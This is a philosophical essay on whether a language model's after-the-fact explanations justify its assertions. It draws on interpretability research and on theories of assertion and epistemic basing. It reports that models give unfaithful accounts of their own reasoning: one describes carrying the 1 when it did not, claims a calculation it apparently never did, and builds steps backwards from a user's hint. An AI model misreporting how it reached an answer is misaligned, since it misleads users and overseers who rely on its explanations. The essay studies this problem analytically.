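# Whether a language model's after-the-fact reasons justify what it has asserted

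## The question, and a case that shows it

An assertion is a speech act that puts something forward as true, such as stating, claiming or reporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of claiming that oranges are citruses. A hearer can always ask "why do you say that?", and many philosophers think the speaker then owes an answer. According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion*, one influential view is that whoever asserts a proposition becomes committed to its truth. Theories that develop this view are called commitment accounts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce statements, and they nearly always supply reasons when a user asks for them. It is harder to tell whether those reasons justify the statement, as a speaker's reasons should, and a simple arithmetic example shows why.

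### How one model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the inner workings of its lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of "features", components that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a topic or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or swapped some of those features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as they had predicted from the map.

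One of their prompts was 36+59. The model answered 95, and it got there by two routes running side by side.

One route estimates the sum. Features that respond to numbers of about the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for a sum near 92. The other route finds the exact last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed what the researchers call a lookup table feature. It works like the entry in a memorised addition table which says that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

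Neither route is enough alone, but together they leave one candidate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), and only 95 is within five of 92. The model doesn't use columns, so it never carries a 1 from the ones to the tens.

In a chat, the researchers then told the model to answer the sum in one word. It answered 95, and they asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It described the method that schools teach, saying it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. To check whether the chat setting had made the model add differently, Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in the longer conversation. They found the same set of features as in the bare sum.

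There are reasons to be cautious about the map. The stand-in copies the model imperfectly, the researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they offer their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is typical. But the lookup feature does seem to contribute to the model's arithmetic. It was also active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped the feature for its 9-plus-9 neighbour, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 plus 9. Other groups have found similar things with other tools. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues in which models did arithmetic through a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm, and further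 work in which models encoded numbers partly by their last digits.

Lindsey and colleagues point to training to explain why a model would add one way and describe another. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain addition talk about carrying. It learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted the network until it produced the right answers, without anyone showing it a method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, offers the same explanation and adds that the model seems unaware of its own strategy.

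### Three questions about the reply

As arithmetic, the reply is correct. Adding the tens and ones separately gives 36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95, and carrying the 1 is a compact way of writing this. Anyone who doubted the answer could follow the steps and would then be justified in accepting it.

The reply is mostly false as an account of what happened, although the pairing of 6 with 9 did fix the last digit. One could defend it by reading the researchers' question as a request for a demonstration. A teacher who asks a pupil "how do you get that?" often wants just that, and the reply is a fine demonstration. But "I added" is phrased as a report of what the model did, and a hearer who took it that way would form a false belief.

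That false belief could matter because carrying works on numbers of any length. A speaker who really got 95 by carrying should also be able to add twelve-digit numbers, but one who combined an estimate with a memorised last digit might fail on longer sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* reports experiments in which training improved a model's internal representation of numbers, but exact accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits.

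The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* asks how a difference in thinking between two people who publish identical texts could matter to a reader who sees only the text. It argues that the difference matters because how to interpret a text, and how to deal with whoever published it, depend on the process behind it. The addition example suggests that the process matters for some purposes but not others. A pupil who did carry the 1 could write the model's reply word for word. Both replies would be equally good proofs, but only the pupil's would truthfully report how the answer was reached.

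The teacher can also hold the pupil to the method later. If the next sum is 47 + 38 and the pupil writes 75, the teacher can point out that the pupil forgot to carry, and the pupil, having claimed the method, has to fix the answer or explain. Neither the proof nor the map of the model's features can show whether anything comparable holds for the model.

So "did the model justify its answer?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

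- Does the reply support the claim?
- Does the reply report what produced the claim?
- Does the speaker become bound by the reply?

To check whether the reasons support the claim, a hearer needs only the claim and the reasons. Checking whether the reasons accurately report how the speaker reached the claim takes evidence about the speaker's internal workings, which in this case required a research team and a map of features. Whether the reasons bind the speaker shows in what the speaker does next and what others may then demand. A reply can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, "It looked about right" might be an honest report from someone who guessed, but it hardly supports 95.

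Ordinary English uses "reason" and "justification" for all of this, so this report defines three terms. A justification for a claim is a set of considerations that support it. A ground is a reason on which the speaker's claim or belief is actually based. The carrying method justifies the answer 95, but it was not the model's ground. (Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason someone's ground, which they call the "basing relation".) Faithfulness, a term from AI research, is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what actually produced the answer. The reply about 36 + 59 has low but not zero faithfulness.

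### Why an answer can come before its reasons

A language model writes in small pieces. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the procedure. The model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might get the highest probability. The model adds a likely token to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first train a model to predict tokens across an enormous body of text, then on examples of good conversation and human rankings of its answers.

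This means that in the chat about the sum, the explanation could not have helped produce the answer, because "95" was already written before the explanation began. The answer could have helped shape the explanation, since it was part of the input. Reasons that come after an answer has been given or settled are called post-hoc justification. The term is not a criticism. Mathematicians often see that a theorem must be true before they can prove it, and this doesn't make the proof any worse.

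Many current models write out their working before the final answer, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can help produce the answer. If the researchers had asked for the working first, the model might have written out the 15 and the carried 1 and then used them. The same words that misdescribed the process when they came after the answer could then have described it fairly well.

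The order of the text doesn't settle the matter. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and those features shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. So a model can plan the end of a passage before it writes the beginning.

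Anthropic describes the same thing happening with reasons. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its trace was faithful, and the researchers could see features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When the user gave a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead to it. Those steps were post-hoc even though they appeared before the answer, so the definition has to include answers already settled as well as answers already given.

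A model may still have internal workings worth reporting. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The addition routes are a counterexample. The network computes the sum in a particular way, so the model's account of how it does this can be wrong.

### Whether a model asserts anything

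Asking what a speaker owes assumes that there is a speaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements in *AI assertion*. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their job is to be true or informative. Those who deal with the system must also be able to sanction it, since assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Models trained only to predict the next token fail the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but on this view they still cannot be sanctioned.

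As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn count a loss of credibility as a sanction only if it is bad for the one who loses it. It is therefore not enough that users can track a chatbot's reliability and developers retrain it when it errs. They imagine a thermometer with a feedback button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. It lacks interests, which would probably require consciousness or at least caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots have either.

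Williams and Bayne take this objection seriously, along with the objections that chatbots do not understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, and cannot keep track of what a listener thinks. But they also find much to support the view that chatbots make assertions, since chatbots shift between claiming, asking, warning and pretending, and to an impressive degree defend, explain and retract their claims. They propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhat like a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler partially has some of the capacities involved in asserting. Williams and Bayne do not count the thermometer as a proto-asserter, partly because it cannot defend or explain its readings.

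This last argument relies on the same behaviour that the sum calls into question. If explaining its claims helps bring a chatbot closer to asserting, it matters whether the explanations must be true or need only sound like the ones people give.

A more recent experiment gives the sceptics some support. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it or having grounds for it. The models mostly recognised that the sentence was odd, and found it less odd when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. That change raised their acceptance of the sentence by 40 points on average, or 53 when they reasoned first. But the models'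 inferences about another speaker who said such a sentence did not fit what they themselves would say in that speaker's position, and their reasoning traces suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned it "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". This is evidence about how models judge assertions, so it bears only indirectly on whether they make any.

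Some philosophers would attribute the assertion to the company behind the chatbot, saying that the chatbot speaks for the company as a child sent to buy flour speaks for her father. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat nobody is in the father's position, since no person composed or endorsed the particular sentence. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also finds that treating chatbots as proxies leaves no speaker responsible for what is said. Its author must then either deny that chatbots speak at all or widen the notion of responsibility to include them.

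This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that a model's outputs can be assertions. The three questions depend on this assumption to different degrees. Support does not depend on it at all, since a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. The accuracy of a report requires only a sentence that means something and can therefore be false. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbot sentences meet this requirement through the ordinary conventions of language, even if the chatbot means nothing by them. Bindingness is the only one of the three that requires someone who can be bound.

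The answers are useful even to a reader who thinks that models assert nothing, because people already treat their outputs as assertions. They ask a chatbot why, weigh the reply, and act on it. In doing so they apply the standards that go with assertion, and we can ask whether the replies meet those standards without first deciding whether the standards properly apply to models. A model might fall short because it was never a participant in the practice of assertion, or because it is a participant but doesn't meet the obligations that come with that. We can recognize the second kind of failure only if we grant that the model is a speaker.

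## What a challenge obliges the asserter to do

The teacher in the arithmetic example can hold a pupil both to an answer and to the method the pupil claims to have used. Commitment accounts try to explain what gives her that right, but they disagree about what the speaker's commitment involves. In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro distinguishes liability accounts, on which the speaker accepts a penalty if the claim turns out to be untrue, from what he calls dialectical norm accounts, on which the speaker accepts a duty to respond when others challenge the claim. The difference matters here because reasons have an obvious use only if the speaker has a duty to respond.

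### Vouching for a claim

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed the liability account at the start of the twentieth century. His model was the affidavit, a formal statement that someone swears before a notary or magistrate. Whoever swears one agrees to suffer "evil consequences" if it isn't true. Peirce thought that everyday assertions work the same way with less ceremony. The usual penalty is damage to the speaker's reputation for telling the truth, and a good enough excuse can avert it. As a first pass, the view comes to something like this:

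A speaker asserts that p by saying that p and thereby deliberately risking bad consequences if p turns out to be false.

This description is incomplete, because it also fits a bet. Someone who bets that it will snow loses money if it doesn't, but hasn't asserted that it will. Peirce seems to have thought that an asserter must also intend to give other people a reason to believe the claim.

The account explains why an assertion normally shows what the speaker believes and gives a hearer some reason to believe it too, since people don't usually risk their reputations on things they doubt. It also explains that speakers who take a claim back are ending that risk. But it doesn't obviously explain why speakers should have to give reasons for their claims.

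Shapiro illustrates this with a detective who declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." If someone produces an apparent proof of Smith's innocence, the detective has to explain what is wrong with it or eat the hat. But if someone only asks for evidence of Smith's guilt, the detective can reply "Just wait and you'll see", and it isn't clear that the detective thereby breaks any obligation or even loses any credibility. We might still feel that the detective owes us some evidence, but that may be because the detective has also, in effect, asserted that Smith is guilty. The duty would then come from asserting, and we would still need to explain why asserting creates it.

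Some philosophers think the guarantee brings the duty with it. Gary Watson, for example, says the duty to "make good" on a claim is a secondary commitment that follows from a primary commitment to the claim's being defensible. Shapiro answers that the detective could just as well promise to eat the hat if Smith's guilt proves indefensible, and "Just wait and you'll see" would still be an acceptable reply. A speaker who guaranteed to defend the claim personally whenever anyone challenged it would have a duty to give reasons, but only because the guarantee included that duty.

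A company could take the same limited responsibility for a chatbot. A calculator maker might refund anyone who gets a wrong sum without owing customers an explanation of how the calculator adds. If a chatbot's developer compensated users for its errors in this way, they would be better protected, but nobody would have justified any of the chatbot's answers.

### Answering for a claim

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, starts from the duty to respond. He describes language as a "game of giving and asking for reasons", in which each assertion changes what the players may do and what they must do. Shapiro's general formula for accounts of this type has two clauses. If a speaker S asserts that p, then for as long as S doesn't retract it:

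1. S must respond to appropriate challenges by citing "some warrant" for the truth of p, by neutralising the challenge, or by retracting the assertion.
2. If someone challenges a hearer H who has also asserted p, then H may, unless something defeats this, answer that S asserted it and so pass the job of justifying it to S.

The justificatory burden is the duty to defend a claim or withdraw it when someone properly challenges it. Deferral is defending a claim by pointing to someone else who asserted it. Brandom thinks that neither makes sense without the other, since other people can rely on an asserter's word only because the asserter is answerable for it.

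Suppose Dana tells her colleagues that the bridge is closed, and Eli says that it's open. Dana has several ways to respond:

- She can infer her claim from other claims that she is entitled to make: "They close it when the wind passes 50 miles an hour, and it's blowing at 60."
- She can invoke her authority as an observer: "I've just driven past the barriers."
- She can defer to another speaker: "The traffic police announced it."
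- She can show that Eli isn't entitled to his own claim: "You're reading yesterday's bulletin."
- She can retract: "Maybe I've got that wrong."

To be entitled to a claim, in this sense, is to have adequate warrant for it.

These answers differ in how much they depend on Dana's past. The argument from the wind works even if she hadn't thought of it before Eli spoke. The appeal to observation fails if she never drove past the barriers. Deferral requires that the police announced the closure, but not that their announcement convinced her. So a speaker may meet a challenge with a sound argument she thinks up on the spot, but not with an observation she makes up.

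On Brandom's account, it is generally enough for Dana to cite a warrant. She doesn't have to prove Eli wrong, whereas in some formal debates a speaker who can't rebut an objection has to withdraw. She can always retract, which ends both her duty and her colleagues' licence to rely on her. But as Shapiro points out, someone who makes claims lightly and drops them whenever anyone objects may lose the authority that lets others defer to them.

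A speaker might also refuse to do any of these things. Fernando Rudy Hiller imagines an employee who tells a colleague that layoffs are coming but won't say more. He argues that someone who disavows the duty in this way can't also have undertaken it, just as nobody makes a promise by saying "I promise to come, but it depends on whether I feel like it." Shapiro replies that the cases differ, because people who promise have to present themselves as intending to do what they promise, while people who assert come under the duty without having to present themselves as accepting it. Brandom calls claims that the speaker refuses to back up "bare assertions" and allows them as exceptions. They couldn't be the rule, because if speakers generally refused to back up their claims, defending a claim by citing someone else's word would make no sense.

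### When a claim needs defending

Most claims are never challenged. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, explains that for Brandom entitlement has a "default and challenge structure", which means that hearers treat a speaker as entitled to a claim unless they have a reason not to. It's hard to see how conversation could work otherwise. If Dana had to justify every claim before anyone accepted it, she would have to justify what she said about the wind, then whatever she said about the weather station to support it, and so on without end.

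A successful challenge suspends the speaker's default entitlement to her claim. Until she vindicates the claim, hearers stop treating her as entitled to it and others as entitled to repeat it on her word. Wanderer contrasts a challenge with a mere request for reasons, which implies no doubt about the claim and which the speaker may perhaps ignore. A speaker who recognises a challenge can't ignore it, because saying nothing has the same effect as giving a poor defence. But a challenge can be improper, so one way to restore entitlement to a claim is to challenge the challenge.

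For Brandom, a challenger must assert something incompatible with the claim and have an equal initial right to be believed, so the challenger has to risk something too. A child who answers every sentence with "why?" doesn't suspend her parents' entitlement to say that it's raining. According to Shapiro, Michael Rescorla favours a much wider rule, on which any request to justify an assertion is an appropriate challenge. Shapiro suggests that there might also be "Socratic" challenges, which show that the claim conflicts with other things the speaker has said or is willing to concede. The speaker could answer a Socratic challenge by giving up one of those other claims.

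The strict and wide rules differ on what happens when a user asks a chatbot "why do you say that?" The user usually makes no contrary claim, so on Brandom's rule there has been no challenge, and the chatbot's reply doesn't affect whether its original statement stands. On Rescorla's rule the question is a challenge, and a bad reply counts against the statement.

Rescorla's rule seems to suit this situation better. People often ask for reasons because they can't judge the claim themselves, as patients do with doctors, so they can't assert the opposite with equal authority. If only an equal could oblige a speaker to give reasons, the hearers who depend most on the speaker could not.

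Even a wide rule needs limits. Marsili, who also finds Brandom's notion of a challenge too narrow, distinguishes two ways a challenge can be inappropriate. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence" and a listener asks "Is that true?", the question is redundant because the conversation has already settled the answer, so the speaker has already discharged the burden of defending the claim. If someone says "Eat the damn cake!", the same question is illegitimate because a command makes no claim, so the speaker never had that burden.

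### Whether it is true, and why the speaker thinks so

Marsili thinks that an asserter takes on both responsibilities that Shapiro distinguishes. He calls liability to criticism for a false claim "accountability", and the duty to answer challenges "discursive responsibility". Either can occur without the other. In one of his examples, a guest at a work dinner bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, knowing that they have other reasons for being away. The others can blame him for spreading a falsehood, but if they ask how he knows, he can say that he was only guessing. A speaker in a debating competition, by contrast, has to defend claims that she openly regards as false, but it would be unfair to blame her for their falsity.

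Challenges also differ in what they call into question:

- "What makes you think that?" concerns the speaker's grounds for the claim.
- "Is that true?" concerns the claim itself, whatever the speaker's grounds were.
- "Do you really know that?" concerns both.

A challenge to the speaker's basis is a grounds-directed challenge, and a challenge to the claim is a truth-directed challenge.

To find out which of these is special to assertion, Marsili compares "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" with the flat statement that Luca kissed Mara. It's fair to ask the guesser "What makes you think that?" and to expect some answer. But the guesser can dismiss "Is that true?" by saying that he doesn't know and only thinks it likely, which someone who made the flat statement can't do as easily.

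Almost any speech act invites a "why?" Casey Johnson uses this as an objection to dialectical norm accounts, since we can ask a questioner "What makes you ask?" and expect either a reason or a withdrawal, and questions aren't assertions. Shapiro replies that nobody defends a question by citing warrant for the truth of what they asked, whereas asserters are expected to defend their claims that way. Marsili likewise defines discursive responsibility by truth-directed challenges, including challenges to the speaker's grounds. He counts a response as satisfying to the extent that it shows the claim to be true, meaning that it gives reasons good enough to settle the matter by the standards of the conversation.

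By this measure the model's explanation of 36 + 59 succeeded, because the carrying method does show that the answer is 95. But if "What makes you think that?" is a question about the model's own grounds, the explanation was a poor answer.

This failure may matter even if we accept Marsili's definition. He wants to distinguish assertions from other speech acts, and a duty that asserters share with guessers doesn't help him do that, but asserters may still have it. If someone who merely guesses owes an answer to "What makes you think that?", it would be odd if someone who asserts owed less.

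"Why do you say that?" can be either sort of challenge, often depending on the hearer's purpose. A hearer needs a proof to check this one answer, but needs to know what the speaker based it on to judge how far to trust the next one.

### Reasons that arrive late

A speaker may make a claim without a good reason and find one only after someone objects. Suppose Ana tells a friend that the museum closes at six, without saying that she is guessing. Her friend objects, thinking it closes at five. Ana checks the museum's website, finds that it does close at six, and tells her friend. Has she vindicated her original claim, or is she only now entitled to make it?

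Ana seems to have defended her original assertion by Shapiro's formula, which requires "some warrant" for the truth of the claim but doesn't specify when the speaker must have acquired it. The duty also lasts as long as the assertion does, so it's natural to judge Ana's defence by what she can offer now. The verdict would be different under a theory that defines assertion by a rule such as "assert only what you know", because Ana broke that rule when she spoke and nothing she finds afterwards can change that.

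Other formulations are stricter. Wanderer says the challenged speaker must "demonstrate entitlement", and people normally demonstrate what they already have. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, the philosophers Kukla and Lance say that assertions are proper if they "are, or can be, doxastically justified". Epistemologists usually call a belief doxastically justified when the person holds it for good reasons, not merely when good reasons exist. The words "can be" seem to allow reasons that a speaker adopts later, but if the usual sense applies, she must hold the belief for those reasons. Ana would pass this test because she now believes the website, but a press officer who recited reasons he found unconvincing would not.

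Ana seems to have had no entitlement to vindicate. A hearer who learned that she was guessing would stop treating her as entitled, and would probably say that she never had been. She might still be thought entitled by default, since a hearer with no contrary information would have taken her word. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, gives this view some support, holding that there would be no entitlements at all if people didn't treat one another as entitled. But Shapiro's version allows that Ana lacked entitlement from the start. He lists a speaker's lack of entitlement among the things that can defeat deferral, and failing to answer a challenge is only one way to lack it.

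On both descriptions, Ana has a warrant to cite once she has checked the website, and others can defer to her from then on. The descriptions disagree about the time before she checked. Suppose a second friend had already repeated the closing time on Ana's word. If checking the website vindicated her original claim, her word was good all along, but if it only licensed a new assertion, the second friend was passing on a guess.

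More plausibly, the second friend was passing on a guess. If the website had given five o'clock, nobody would say that Ana had been entitled to her claim. But she would have had the same evidence when she spoke, namely none, so if she wasn't entitled to the claim in that case, she wasn't entitled to it when the website happened to confirm it.

Backdating also has a practical drawback. If late reasons always justified the original claim retroactively, a speaker could assert anything and look for support only when somebody objected. Shapiro's point about people who assert lightly and then retract would presumably apply to such a speaker too. Hearers who noticed the habit would trust her less, even if she usually found support.

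So a reason found later can justify keeping a claim without making the earlier assertion well founded. With it, Ana can fully answer "Is it true?" If her friend asks what made her think so, she should say "I was guessing, but I've looked it up since," and not present the website as the reason she had all along. Some philosophers, including Adam Leite, think that sincerely declaring a reason can make it one's own, but it's hard to see how a declaration made today could make it the reason for yesterday's assertion.

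Brandom's theory may have a more basic problem with recovering entitlement. Schaefer (2016) argues that the kinds of inference at the centre of the theory make recovery impossible, and he suggests a modification that would allow it. If he is right, the problem seems to affect a speaker who had excellent reasons from the start as much as one who found them late, so it doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions of Ana.

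Unlike Ana, who made her claim without a basis and found one later, the model that answered 95 had a basis for its answer but then described a different one. It is closer to a person who reliably gets things right but can't say how.

### The reporter who can't say why

Brandom's best-known example of such a person is the industrial chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females very accurately but can't explain how she tells them apart. He accepts that she can know that a chick is female. In the 1995 paper he says more generally that someone who can hold beliefs and use concepts may know a particular thing without being able to give reasons for it.

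He denies that a speaker could be like this about everything. A parrot might learn to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermometer reliably registers the temperature, but neither understands what it reports. A human reporter knows what follows from "that's red" and what would count as evidence for it. Brandom gives the example of a toddler who wanders into the living room and announces that the house is on fire. The toddler isn't claiming that it is, because he doesn't know what he would be committing himself to. His seven-year-old sister could claim it. She knows that the family would be in danger and should get out, and that smoke and flames in the kitchen would be evidence. (This is stricter than Williams and Bayne, who treat a toddler's "zoo!" as partway to an assertion.)

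The chicken-sexer can meet the justificatory burden even though she can't point to any feature of the chick. Suppose she calls a chick female and a colleague says it is male. She can invoke her authority as an observer and say that she looked and can tell. If that isn't enough, she can cite her record. The chicks she calls female nearly always grow into hens, which is a good reason to think this one will.

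This defence is available only if she knows her record. If she doesn't, she may know that the chick is female and still have no defence to offer, so under Shapiro's formula she would have to neutralise the challenge or retract. Her colleague might still be able to defend the claim. Wanderer notes that a hearer can treat an expert's word as evidence, reasoning that she is reliable about such things and that she said this. The hearer then isn't deferring to her, and the inference works even if she doesn't know she is reliable. Knowing something is therefore different from being able to defend it, and the burden concerns the defence.

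Now suppose that she does know her record but finds "I can just tell" embarrassing, so she falsely says that she goes by the shape of the wings. If wing shape does separate males from females, she has given a sound argument but a false account of her grounds, much as the model did with its carried 1. If it doesn't, she has given a bad argument for a claim she was entitled to make. Either way, her record is no evidence that the wing method works, because she never used it, and an apprentice who trusted the method because of her record would be making a mistake. "I can't tell you how I do it, but I'm very rarely wrong" is less satisfying to hear, but it supports the claim and is true of her. A language model that got nearly all two-digit sums right could give the same answer, provided it had some way of knowing how accurate it was.

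## When a reason is the speaker's own ground

The chicken-sexer who falsely says that she judges a chick's sex by the shape of its wings may be giving a good reason for her claim, but it isn't the reason she made it. Philosophers often explain this difference with an example of two jurors.

### Two jurors, one verdict

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who hear the same strong evidence against Mr Mansour. Both correctly conclude that he is guilty, Miss Knowit because of the evidence and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

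Someone has propositional justification for a belief if she has sufficient reasons for it, whether or not she holds it. Both jurors have propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified. As Silva and Oliveira explain in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, doxastic justification also requires an appropriate connection between the belief and the reasons, which most epistemologists take to be the basing relation.

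If a friend asked Miss Not to explain her verdict, she could list the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints as well as Miss Knowit could. But if the laboratory then announced that it had mixed up the fingerprints, Miss Knowit would become less sure, while Miss Not would waver only if something like Mansour's appearance changed, perhaps if he came to court in a good suit. Silva and Oliveira credit Thomas Kelly with a similar idea, that the conditions under which people would keep believing something show their actual reasons for believing it.

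A bad reason can still be someone's ground for a belief, but not everything that causes a belief is a ground for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because of a message in a fortune cookie, with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The message is Bobby's own reason, though a terrible one, whereas the lesion explains why Jessie has her beliefs without being her reason for them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the same issue for AI systems, and leaves open whether an account of a system's decision should identify something like Bobby's reason or only whatever explains the output.

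A belief can also be based on good reasons and still be unjustified. Another of Turri's jurors, Miss Improper, infers Mansour's guilt from the evidence, but only because she reads in her tea leaves that such evidence makes guilt likely. Turri concludes that justification depends on how people use their reasons as well as on which reasons they use.

Suppose a user describes to a language model a plant she has found beside a ditch. It has white flowers, lacy leaves and a smooth stem with purple blotches. She mentions that she has been reading about the death of Socrates, and asks what the plant is. The model answers that it is hemlock. When she asks why, the model cites the blotched stem.

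That is a good reason, because purple blotches on a smooth stem are a well-known sign of poison hemlock. But Socrates died by drinking hemlock, and the mention of him might have been enough to produce the answer. If it was, the model resembles Miss Not, because it had good evidence, gave the right answer because of something else, and cited the evidence when asked.

### Reasons as causes

Most theories of basing are causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they hold that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. The reason might have produced the belief, or it might sustain it now.

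On this view the blotches are the model's ground only if they helped to produce the answer. We could test this by deleting them from the description and asking again, then restoring them and deleting Socrates. If the model outputs "hemlock" without Socrates but not without the blotches, the blotches look like its ground. If it outputs "hemlock" both times, either detail may have been enough on its own, and we would have to delete both to learn more.

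The main difficulty for causal theories is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets so rattled that he drops his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Similarly, the purple blotches might make the plant's description read like the opening of a murder mystery, and the model might say "hemlock" because such stories tend to use that poison. Deleting the blotches would then change the answer, but the model wouldn't have used them as evidence about the plant.

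Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude these chains. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, so the spilled tea breaks the link between Sylvia and the belief about the leg. But his theory also excludes ordinary chains of reasoning. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from the first, the theory implies that her second conclusion doesn't rest on the original evidence. That would make the theory hard to apply to a language model, whose answers typically depend on many successive steps of computation.

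Ru Ye proposes instead that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes it supports the belief. The man with the tea doesn't think Sylvia's arrival is evidence about his leg. Turri suggests that the reason must cause the belief in a way that shows one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. The man has no such trait leading him from seeing Sylvia to a belief about his leg.

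Turri's version suggests that the model's answer should also depend on the blotches through a general ability to identify plants from their features. To test this, we could describe a similar plant with a hairy stem and no blotches and see whether the model suggests wild carrot. If its answers changed sensibly across many such descriptions, the murder-mystery explanation would become much less likely.

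Causal theories also allow a reason to become the ground of a belief after the belief has formed. On Ye's account, this happens once the reason sustains the belief. If the user asks about the plant again ten messages later, the reason the model has already written down may help explain why it still says "hemlock". That reason could then be a ground for the later reply, though not for the first one.

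### The lawyer who trusted the cards

Some philosophers doubt that a reason has to cause a belief, largely because of a case Keith Lehrer published in 1971. A lawyer is defending a man accused of eight murders. The evidence points to the man in the first seven, and everyone assumes the man committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because of a card reading.

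He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows that the cards were right, and recognizes that it does. But the murders were so horrible that he badly wants to believe one culprit committed all eight. The reasoning alone could never have overcome that wish, and only the cards keep him convinced.

Lehrer thinks the lawyer now knows that his client is innocent. If he does, and knowledge requires a belief to rest on good reasons, then his belief must rest on the complicated reasoning, since that is his only good reason, even though it doesn't cause the belief. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing. He says it seems wrong to call the lawyer's belief knowledge, or even justified, if the cards alone fix it. *Epistemic Reasons II* adds that the case counts against causal theories only if the evidence makes no difference at all to whether the lawyer believes,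 and that it's hardly obvious he knows in that case.

Marshall Swain tried to preserve Lehrer's verdict while still using causes to explain what a belief is based on. On his counterfactual theory, a belief can also be based on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose the cards had never persuaded the lawyer, but he still had the complicated reasoning and believed his client was innocent. He could have believed this only if he no longer wished for a single culprit. Without that wish to block it, the reasoning would have caused his belief, so Swain counts the reasoning as one of the lawyer's grounds.

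Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates how long it takes to swing. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round, but she knows that each can be worked out from the other. If she had somehow held both beliefs without taking the measurement, Tolliver argues, her belief about the swing would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to count a conclusion as a ground for its own premise.

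A counterfactual theory also makes it very easy for something to count as a language model's ground. Suppose the user's mention of Socrates produced the answer, but the blotches would have produced it if she hadn't mentioned him. Swain's theory may then count the blotches as a ground. This reassures the user somewhat that the model could have identified the plant properly, but it doesn't show that the model did so. Reasons that a model comes up with only when asked are harder to count as grounds, because Swain requires a person to have the reason by the time she holds the belief. The carried 1 in the model's account of 36 + 59 wouldn't be a ground for its first answer unless the model had already worked out the carry.

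Doxastic theories drop the causal requirement. In the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. (Tolliver's version adds a condition to get the direction right in the pendulum case.) The lawyer easily counts as believing for his reasons. But so would Miss Not if she recognised that the evidence against Mansour was strong, even though only his looks persuaded her. Yet she was supposed to be the clear example of someone who doesn't believe for good reasons.

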